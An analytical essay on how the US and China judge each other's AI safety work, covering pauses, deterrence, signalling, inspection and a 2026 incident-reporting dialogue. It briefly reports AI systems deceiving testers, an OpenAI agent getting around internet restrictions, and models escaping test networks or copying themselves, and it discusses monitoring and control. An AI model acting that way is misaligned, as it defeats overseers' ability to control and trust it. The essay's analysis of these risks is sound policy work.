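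Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, gave two explanations of the essay in two days. In *胡锡进：美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* (2026), he wrote that Amodei had run into a problem he could not handle, not suddenly discovered a duty to humanity. Dulles had similarly explained Soviet restraint as a sign of weakness. The next day, in *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), Hu accepted that Amodei wanted to reduce the risk, but argued that he also wanted the slowdown to serve as a cage for Chinese AI. This second explanation is hard to dismiss as prejudice, because Amodei had openly asked for the restrictions.

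In *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Tsinghua University researcher Sun Chenghao says that Amodei's measures could have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property. But he says they could easily turn into competition policy if people came to judge them by whether they slowed China down.

The Global Times investigation went further and tried to check whether the Americans were sincere. Its reporters argued that a company that believed in slowing down would slow down. They looked at computing deals, new models and plans to sell shares, and found the companies speeding up in all three areas. This was a fair way to test a public promise, but the reporters looked only at signs of capability. The article never mentions OpenAI's August pause, which the Chinese business press had covered a month earlier.

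The news of the pause had reached China. The reporters may have left it out because it did not suit their argument, in which case the cause was disbelief rather than poor visibility. Or they may have thought a two-week pause was trivial compared with contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, especially since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Newspapers and columnists are also poor evidence of what China's intelligence services concluded.

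### A delay nobody outside can time

Anthropic announced a longer delay on November 30, 2026. It had put off *pretraining*, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei, quoted in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the company's weights and its work on *alignment*, which means getting a model to do what people intend. He said no incident had prompted it, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

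A blogger asked how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay had happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the actual one. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two models on November 9, so a Chinese analyst watching its releases would have seen no pause.

The best outside evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, in which it said it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone some work. But a reader in Beijing could not learn from a prospectus whether the staff spent those weeks on safety, and UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay.

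Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it would not use the model for research aimed at making later ones more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety. Even a spy who could see the model running during those two weeks might be unable to tell safety research from capability research, since a study of why a model makes mistakes can help engineers make it safer or more capable.

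Observers can also lose track of which work has stopped. *會欺騙還擅自行動！OpenAI暫緩推出GPT-6.1 Astra 因安全性「退化」*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, explains that the model OpenAI declined to release in September was not the one that had reached the chatbot. OpenAI had decided not to resume training the model that had reached the chatbot. A foreign analyst could easily have mistaken the two decisions for one, or counted the same pause twice after reading about it in August and again in September.

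### What Americans can learn from Chinese frameworks

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so an American laboratory can test how they respond to dangerous requests, as an American government center did with DeepSeek. Chinese analysts have a harder time testing the best American models because, as Hu Dingkun notes, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their use in China.

But Americans cannot tell from a downloaded model which earlier versions failed, whether the company delayed anything, or how it controls more powerful systems that it uses only internally. For that, they have to rely largely on what Chinese institutions publish about themselves.

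The government's governance framework is one such document. Another is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization. It sets red lines that a model should not cross and yellow lines that serve as early warnings. An American engineer could learn what the framework treats as dangerous and try its methods, but the document does not show how many Chinese companies follow it.

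Drexel and Anthropic judged China more by its laboratories' habits than by such documents, while Sheehan gave weight to the wording of the article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. These judgments are compatible because a change in what officials are willing to discuss can appear in the journal long before any laboratory changes how it tests a model.

Anthropic's count of the leading Chinese laboratories that had published test results could also make some of them look better than they are, because even a long report may leave out the worst results.

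### Deterrence that depends on watching

Some proposals for preventing an AI race assume that rivals can see each other's AI programs well. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. If one state seemed close to controlling superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and missiles later. Each state would hold back because it knew its rivals would do this.

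AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) identifies four weaknesses in the plan:

- It relies mainly on computing power, chips and data centers as signs of progress, but a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, needed far less infrastructure than comparable American models.
- A breakthrough may come too quickly for a rival to notice it and respond.
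- Many laboratories at many sites would stretch any intelligence service.
- The spying that MAIM requires could itself cause a crisis, because a spy who monitors a project can also steal from it.

These weaknesses could lead to two opposite mistakes. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakenly conclude that superintelligence was near, and sabotage the project. Or they might miss a new design that did bring superintelligence near.

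Safety measures would be even harder to see under MAIM. None of the usual indicators distinguishes a careful program from an equally large but reckless one. If state A bought more chips to monitor its models, as OpenAI's 20 percent estimate suggests it might have to, state B could treat the purchase as a reason to attack.

MAIM would also make announcements of a pause less believable. AI Frontiers warns that a state might spread false information to make its progress look slower and so avoid sabotage. Falsely announcing a safety pause would be a good way to do this, so other states would find it hard to tell A's real pause from a racing state's false one.

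Even a real pause in AI development may not be evidence of caution. Delaney considers how Washington might explain a slowdown if it gave in to a Chinese threat against American data centers. To avoid looking weak, it might cite its own safety concerns. Chinese officials who believed this would overestimate American concern about safety and might expect the slowdown to continue after the threat had gone.

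In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, measured by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. UA.News reports that Pachocki admitted laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Rival governments will find it even harder than two American companies do to compare their models this way.

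### When little is visible because little is being done

All these obstacles could become an excuse. Someone could defend any careless laboratory by saying that its safety work is secret.

OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports the more suspicious view. The company had suitable tools for monitoring its agents during a dangerous test but had not used them. Before July, a foreigner who thought OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate would have been closer to the truth than one who assumed that a leading company would monitor such a test and had kept quiet about how.

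How much silence reveals depends on how often careful laboratories speak. Suppose A's officials think there is an even chance that a laboratory in B is careful. They expect a careful laboratory to publish test results half the time and a careless one to do so 10 percent of the time. If the laboratory publishes nothing, the chance that it is careful falls to:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 36 percent

Now suppose that B's secrecy rules are strict, so even a careful laboratory would publish only 20 percent of the time. The same silence then lowers the chance that the laboratory is careful to only 47 percent, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9) is about 0.47.

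Anthropic's figure of 3 in 13 is therefore stronger evidence of carelessness if careful Chinese laboratories are free to publish safety reports and would gain customers by doing so than if officials discourage publication or nobody in China expects such reports. An American analyst who assumes that a Chinese laboratory would publish as American ones do is mirror imaging, even if the laboratory turns out to be careless.

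### How to tell hidden work from missing work

If a laboratory tests its models thoroughly, some should fail, and some of those failures should delay or change a product, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. A laboratory that claims to test everything but has never held anything back may have unusually safe models, but more likely its tests are easy or its managers ignore the results.

A delay is easier to believe when people outside the company knew the original schedule. After OpenAI's August announcement, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of an Astra release that month at only 13 percent, according to Eastmoney, so they expected a real delay. People outside Anthropic had no published start date for pretraining against which to judge a delay.

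How accidents are discovered is also evidence of whether safeguards work. If they do, the developer should usually find a problem before the victim does, and find it faster as its monitoring improves. OpenAI's reported time to detection fits this pattern, falling from about a week in July to 15 minutes in September, but the company supplied both numbers and the incidents were different.

It is hard for a laboratory to hide completely what its staff work on. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was reassigning more than 100 other employees. If so, some of them should start publishing different research, and the company should advertise fewer jobs like their old ones. Foreign analysts could look for the same changes at a Chinese laboratory that said it had made safety a priority. Safety staff working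 in secret would leave fewer traces, but a large team would probably still recruit, publish research or have former members.

Outsiders can write tests that the developer of an open-weight model has never seen and run them on successive versions. If each version resists misuse better than the last, somebody has probably been working on preventing misuse. If a model does well only on published tests, its makers may just have trained it to pass them.

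Foreign analysts would learn more from China's enforcement than from another framework. They could look for a case in which regulators stopped a model because it had tried to escape control, rather than because of what it wrote about politics. One such case would show that *anquan* covered loss of control in practice. If regulators had seen several serious escapes and never acted, the framework's warnings would be weak evidence that they took the risk seriously.

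The strongest evidence of a state's AI safety work would be dated records from inside a laboratory, such as a test plan written before a release, the results showing a failure, and the order that stopped the work. These records would distinguish secret safety work from none at all. A foreign government would need inspectors or a highly skilled spy to see them.

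## Whether empathy, signals or inspection can reduce the mistrust

Few governments would let a rival's inspectors read the results of failed tests at their laboratories. Asking officials to imagine how their own conduct looks to the rival is much easier, but whether that helps depends on whether the rival is greedy or merely afraid. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) bases its advice to Washington on this distinction.

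### Imagining the other side's fears

Booth and Wheeler use the term *security dilemma sensibility* for the ability to see that a rival may be acting out of fear and that one's own side may have caused that fear. Duck of Minerva's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* turns the idea into questions for American officials about how American actions feed China's distorted view of American intentions, and how much of China's unwelcome behavior is a response to the United States.

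Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested whether considering the other side's perspective helps in *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024). They gave members of the public in China and the United States parallel scenarios about a military confrontation, one in the South China Sea and the other near Hawaii. People in both countries thought their own side was defending itself and the other side was on the offensive. The Chinese respondents had a much more negative view of American intentions than the Americans had of Chinese ones.

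The researchers asked some people to consider the other side's perceptions before choosing a policy. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, reports that the exercise made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own. The same exercise made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate after such a step, because they took it as a sign of weakness.

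The exercise seems to have strengthened what the Chinese respondents already believed. Someone who thinks a rival is aggressive will imagine aggressive thoughts when asked to take its perspective. If an official in state A believes that B wants to dominate the world, and her minister asks her what B was thinking when it paused a training run, she may give a more detailed account of B's plot.

The data are from 2016, and American opinion of China has since worsened. Abbe cites Pew surveys in which the share of Americans calling China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024. Attitudes have softened a little since then, but 71 percent still had an unfavorable view in 2026. Abbe suspects that Americans might now react more as the Chinese respondents did. Nobody has repeated the experiment, and none of these scenarios involved AI.

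Officials might also react differently from the public, but probably less differently than people assume. In a separate analysis, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and found that political scientists had exaggerated the gap between the two groups.

Other results are more encouraging. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports a three-wave survey experiment with 6,292 people, in which prompts to take another country's perspective modestly raised support for cooperating with China or India on climate change or nuclear proliferation. But the whole effect came from people with weak attachments to a political party, who are less likely than strong partisans to run a government. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reuses survey data from China and the United States and finds that perspective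 taking reduces the desire to escalate. That finding is hard to reconcile with the result that Kertzer and his coauthors published.

Explaining the security dilemma to people may not help either. Mark Bell and Quek surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider reasons to feel less threatened, such as the two countries' trade, their nuclear weapons, the difference between defensive and offensive arms, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat, according to *Faculty members*, a University of Hong Kong page that summarizes Quek's research. If many officials think like these respondents, teaching them Jervis's ideas will not change policy.

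### Why competition distorts the exercise

Abbe describes a "perspective paradox", in which competition makes understanding the other side more important but also brings out the biases that prevent it. In an experiment in China's Zhejiang province, taking a partner's perspective led people to send the partner more money in a game set up as cooperative, but less in one set up as competitive. Jason Pierce and his colleagues found that perspective taking in a competition could also make people more willing to lie, apparently because they expected the other person to act selfishly.

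Trying to work out what a rival is thinking can still help when both sides do it. In a simulated arms race, pairs of Canadian participants reached more peaceful outcomes and larger joint gains when both players were good at this. Pairs in which both players felt a lot of sympathy for each other had fewer peaceful outcomes. Officials therefore may not need to like a rival to deal with it sensibly, and a summit that creates warm feelings may not improve their judgment.

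Chinese people seem to be at least as good as Americans at seeing other points of view, so a lack of that skill probably doesn't explain the Chinese result, in which participants trusted American intentions less. In one test of the skill, participants followed a partner's instructions to move objects in a grid and had to allow for what the partner couldn't see. About 65 percent of the Americans either asked for clarification or moved the wrong object at some point. Only one Chinese participant did so, and only once. The difference may have more to do with the task than with national character, since a similar study found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese adults.

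Researchers also seldom have a way to check whether anyone has taken a rival government's perspective correctly, because even historians may not know what that government was thinking. Researchers can tell when people are trying harder to imagine another person's thoughts, but there is little evidence that trying harder makes people more accurate.

For this reason, Abbe recommends looking for information about the other side's view and using it to test assumptions. Until 2020, an Army course at Fort Leavenworth taught officers a simple way to start. They wrote down how Americans saw themselves, how they saw the adversary, how the adversary saw them and how it saw itself. The gaps between the answers showed them where to look for evidence. (Abbe uses "mirror imaging" for the case in which both sides hold the same hostile picture, which is Bronfenbrenner's mirror image.)

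An AI analyst could adapt this by making predictions that could prove wrong. If she thinks Chinese officials see American chip controls as containment, she should predict what they will say and do when Washington loosens the controls, then record whether she was right. Comparing her predictions with what happened would also protect her against mirror imaging in the usual sense. The method works only if officials abroad say and do enough in public for her to check the predictions.

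### How large a signal has to be

Officials can't read a rival's mind, but they can watch what it gives up. A sacrifice works as a costly signal because a dangerous state would be less willing to make it. The sacrifice must be large enough to deter a state that is only pretending to be sincere, but small enough that a sincere one will still make it.

Suppose A will restrain its AI program if B proves it is cautious. A's restraint is worth 8 points to a greedy B, which would use it to get ahead, and 6 to a cautious B. For each month that B pauses its own training, a greedy B loses 3 points, because it badly wants the lead, and a cautious B loses 1.

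A greedy B would fake a two-month pause, since it would lose 6 points but gain 8. It would not fake a three-month pause, since it would lose 9. A cautious B would gain from any pause shorter than six months. So A could learn which kind of state it faces from a pause of three to five months, but not from a two-month pause.

These numbers are invented, but they show why a rival could reasonably give little weight to a two-week pause even if it believed the pause had happened. To judge such a pause, A has to know roughly how much B values the lead. If A gets this wrong, it may trust an insincere state or dismiss a sincere one.

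People are harder to reassure than such calculations suggest. In a laboratory reassurance game, signals eased the security dilemma, but players cooperated clearly less often than the mathematical model predicted. Reassurance also depended heavily on how much trust there was at the start, so signals work best between states that already trust each other and need reassurance least.

Senders may also overestimate how much a signal will impress the other side. In Quek's experiments on threats, players who cared a lot about winning were more willing to pay to prove it, as the theory predicts, but their opponents did not back down as often as the players who paid had expected. If reassurance has the same problem, the managers of a laboratory that gave up months of work could believe they had proved their caution while foreign officials dismissed it as publicity.

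Officials usually interpret signals in groups, which may not reduce mistrust. Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two coauthors (2025) found that groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, then changed their minds less in response to new information. An earlier experiment by Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation, which means valuing an offer less because a rival made it. A committee that has already decided a rival is reckless may need stronger evidence to change its mind than any of its members would need alone.

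Leaders also have to consider their own public. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested ways for a Chinese leader to justify concessions in a territorial dispute. Most of them raised approval, including an appeal to China's peaceful identity and a reminder that conflict would harm its development. Backing down after American military threats lowered approval. Chinese leaders may therefore find it easier to announce a safety pause as their own idea than as a response to an American demand. If an American president boasted that his chip controls had forced the pause, another pause would become less likely.

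### Four ways to pay

Quek divides costly signals into four types according to when the sender incurs the cost. In 2023, researchers at CSET applied his scheme to AI and treated Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude chatbot as a costly signal of restraint, since the company gave up an early chance to win customers. The table explains the four types with illustrative examples.

| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI | What a rival might doubt |
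|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At the start, with no refund | A company scraps a finished model that failed a safety test | Whether the model was any good |
| Tied hands | Only if the sender breaks its word | A law fines any laboratory that skips a test | Whether the government would enforce it |
| Installment cost | Repeatedly, over a period the sender has committed to | A government pays for foreign inspectors to stay for five years | Whether the next government would continue |
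| Reducible cost | At the start, but the sender can recover some of it later | A laboratory pays a large deposit and gets it back as it passes inspections | Whether the inspections are strict |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost could make a signal more credible when they were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. Credible signals with low costs would be useful for AI, because a laboratory in a close race will resist giving up months of work. But the experiments did not involve AI companies, and a general or a minister might not react to a small deposit as Quek's participants did.

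Quek and a coauthor also looked for real cases in which states had wasted money just to prove their resolve, and found almost none. States prefer to spend on something useful. This suggests that the most likely AI signals are measures a government wants anyway, such as better monitoring. Such measures are poor evidence of peaceful aims, because a greedy state also wants AI that obeys it and would pay for monitoring too.

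Good safety work can therefore persuade A that B is careful without persuading it that B is friendly. To show that its aims are peaceful, B would have to give up something that only a greedy state would miss, such as the option of using a new model to break into foreign networks. B would find it very hard to prove that it had given this up. Officials in Washington or Beijing who hope a safety pause will calm fears of domination are probably expecting too much.

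### What inspectors could check

If nobody can confirm B's signals, B can announce a five-month pause, keep training, and still gain A's trust. Inspection prevents this, and it is the only remedy that could also work against a greedy state, because A doesn't have to believe anything B says. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for years.

Hardware is the easiest thing to check. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center, compare the number with sales records and measure the electricity they use. A sudden drop in power use would show that the chips were idle. Steady power use would be harder to interpret, because the same chips could be training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

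To tell these apart, inspectors would need records of what the chips had done. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could take two consecutive copies, repeat the training steps between them on other computers, and check whether the result nearly matched the later copy. If it did, the record for that stretch would have been hard to fake. If the chips kept logs that the developer couldn't alter, inspectors could also check whether the records accounted for all the computing.

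Such a check would expose the most valuable things a laboratory owns, including its weights and training methods. It could instead be run on sealed computers that report only "match" or "no match". Arms control experts have designed similar devices for checking nuclear warheads without revealing how the warheads work. Each side would still have to make sure that the other had not hidden a transmitter in the machine or rigged it to give a false result, which could take years for a government that fears spies.

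Test records are the best evidence of care, and a laboratory could register them without publishing them. Before each test, it would give inspectors a *hash* of the test plan, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the plan, but changing even one word of the plan would produce a different hash. Months later, the inspectors could ask to see the plan and check it against the hash to make sure that nobody had rewritten it after the model failed.

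They would not need to read everything. If B has falsified 5 percent of its records, inspectors who open 20 at random have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one false record:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

With 60 records, the chance is about 95 percent. This relies on the strong assumption that inspectors can recognize a false record. The sample also covers only what the laboratory registered, so it would include nothing from a second laboratory that B never mentioned.

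Undeclared sites are the most serious weakness of any inspection scheme. A defector exposed the Soviet weapons laboratories, so an AI agreement would probably need to protect engineers who report violations. It would also need controls on chips, so that sales records would reveal missing chips if a state filled a secret data center. Neither measure would help much against an advance that needed few chips.

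Inspection could also do harm. If A's inspectors learned that B was only a month behind, A's leaders might cut their own testing, as the teams do in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. Inspectors could lower this risk by reporting only whether B had run the required tests, not how capable its models were. Separating the two would be hard, because a test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon also measures what the model can do.

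If state B refuses to admit inspectors, state A can't be sure why. A careless laboratory would refuse, but a careful one might too if it thought the inspectors would steal its model weights. A can learn more by offering an inspection that protects secrets and seeing whether B still refuses.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

A government can also make a careless rival safer by giving it better equipment, and the United States has tried this with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it began fitting some of its weapons with *permissive action links*, locks that prevent anyone without the code from setting off the weapon. A lock on a Soviet bomb would also protect Americans, so Americans let Soviet officials and scientists know about the idea. The Soviet Union developed controls of its own.

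Later attempts were less successful. The United States declined to share the locks with China in the 1990s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it gave Pakistan equipment and training to help guard its nuclear weapons, but not the locks. American officials worried about revealing how their own weapons worked, and Pakistani officials worried that an American device might contain a hidden switch that would disable their bombs. Both fears were reasonable, but because of them a danger to both countries remained.

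Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has studied these cases, emphasizes how complicated the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a conversation, and the other side's engineers can work out the rest. But a complicated system depends on unwritten know-how, so engineers from both countries have to work together for a long time, which takes trust and exposes secrets. American and Russian laboratories worked together this way in the 1990s to improve the security of Russian nuclear material, but by then the Cold War was over and Russia needed the money.

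AI safety methods differ in how much explanation they require. A Chinese engineer could learn from one sentence to test whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. A monitoring system like OpenAI's may depend on details of the company's models and computers that its engineers would have to explain in person. If the nuclear record is a guide, the United States and China can share the first kind of method now but will need better relations before they can share the second.

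Researchers already publish many AI safety methods, and anyone can try them on an open-weight model. Chinese engineers therefore don't need to install a sealed American device without knowing what is inside it, as they might with nuclear weapons. But a state could also use a published method for another purpose.

### When a safety method makes things worse

A method for controlling an AI system may well make the system more useful, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the explosion bigger. If one state's engineers show a rival how to stop a model from producing deceptive reports about its work, the rival's army gets a more reliable planning tool. American officials who consider China hostile therefore have a real reason to withhold such methods, even though sharing them would also make an accident less likely.

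Sharing is easier to justify for some methods than for others. A warning that a certain kind of training taught a model to deceive its testers would help B avoid the same failure but give it little else. A test for dangerous abilities would give B somewhat more, since engineers could use the scores to make a model more dangerous on purpose. A complete system for controlling agents would help both B's safety and its army the most.

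The other objection is that people take more risks when they feel safer. Suppose B uses an AI agent in ten hospitals, each with a 4 percent chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is about 34 percent. A gives B a method that halves the risk at each hospital. B's officials feel safer and extend the agent to 30 hospitals, which raises the chance of at least one accident to about 45 percent.

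If B had only doubled the number of hospitals, the total risk would have stayed almost the same. In Stafford and colleagues' model of a race between states, a safer technology could similarly tempt both sides to use it. It is uncertain whether this would happen in practice, because B might have extended the agent to 30 hospitals anyway, in which case A's gift would have prevented many accidents. A could offer the method in return for a limit on the number of hospitals, but inspectors would then have to check that B kept to it.

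### The dialogue that began in September 2026

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which differ slightly. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and wrote "in November 2026".

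President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House claimed that he and Xi had agreed on his term, but the Chinese text didn't use it. A Chinese analyst who took the American name literally might think Washington had set up talks about AI far more capable than people, which would fit the belief that the United States is racing to build such AI.

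In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the U.S.-China talks to produce an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected a channel through which either side could promptly warn the other about a serious incident. Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

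The public record does not make clear whether the November exchange took place. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on November 17. Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour and discussed AI among many other subjects. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together. Either government could count this meeting as the promised exchange, but a conversation between presidents does not replace engineers comparing test results. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough.

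Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. A Chinese official who already believed that American talk of safety was a cover for containment would have taken the timing as further evidence. An American official could answer that a hotline doesn't require friendship, since Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 while the United States was restricting exports to the Soviet bloc.

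A hotline works only if somebody answers it. In August 2022, Beijing suspended a military hotline after Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If either side shut off an AI channel in protest, it would be unavailable in a crisis, when both sides would need it most. Officials from the two defense departments met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to work on crisis communication, but the Pentagon gave no details of what they had agreed.

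The governments will first have to decide what counts as an incident. The Chinese term *anquan* covers both loss of control and forbidden content, while an American list of incidents might concentrate on cyberattacks. A useful definition would name events that engineers can recognize, such as an agent that gets out of its test network or a model that copies itself to an outside computer. It would also set a deadline for reporting them, because a warning that arrives after a week may be too late to stop the damage.

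Exchanging "best practices" will do little for trust, because a careless state would share them too. In the earlier worked example, a published safety policy barely changed the views of A's officials for the same reason. Officials could learn much more from reports of accidents, depending on whether they would have found out about the accidents anyway.

Suppose A's officials think B is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful B has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident this year, and a careless B has a 30 percent chance. If A is certain to discover an accident, hiding it is pointless, so a careful B reports it 95 percent of the time and a careless B 80 percent. If A would never discover it, a careful B still reports it 60 percent of the time, but a careless B only 10 percent.

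| What A's officials learn | Chance that B is careful, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|
| B hides an accident that A discovers | 8 percent |
| B reports an accident that A would have discovered anyway | 28 percent |
| B reports an accident that A would never have discovered | 67 percent |

If B reports an accident that A would have discovered anyway, B looks worse to A than before, because careless states have more accidents. B still looks much better than if it had said nothing. A becomes more confident in B than it was at the start only if B reports an accident it could have hidden.

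The most informative disclosure in the dialogue would therefore be a failure that the other government didn't know about. OpenAI's account of the agent that got around its internet restrictions in September is one example, and a Chinese laboratory's report of a model it had quietly stopped would be another. Neither government will want to go first, particularly if its rival's newspapers would print the report as proof of recklessness. They could begin by privately exchanging reports of near misses, with the cause and date of each, and promising not to publish or punish what they learn. If a laboratory then found the same fault in its own systems, its engineers would have a reason to want the next report, whatever they thought of the government that sent it.
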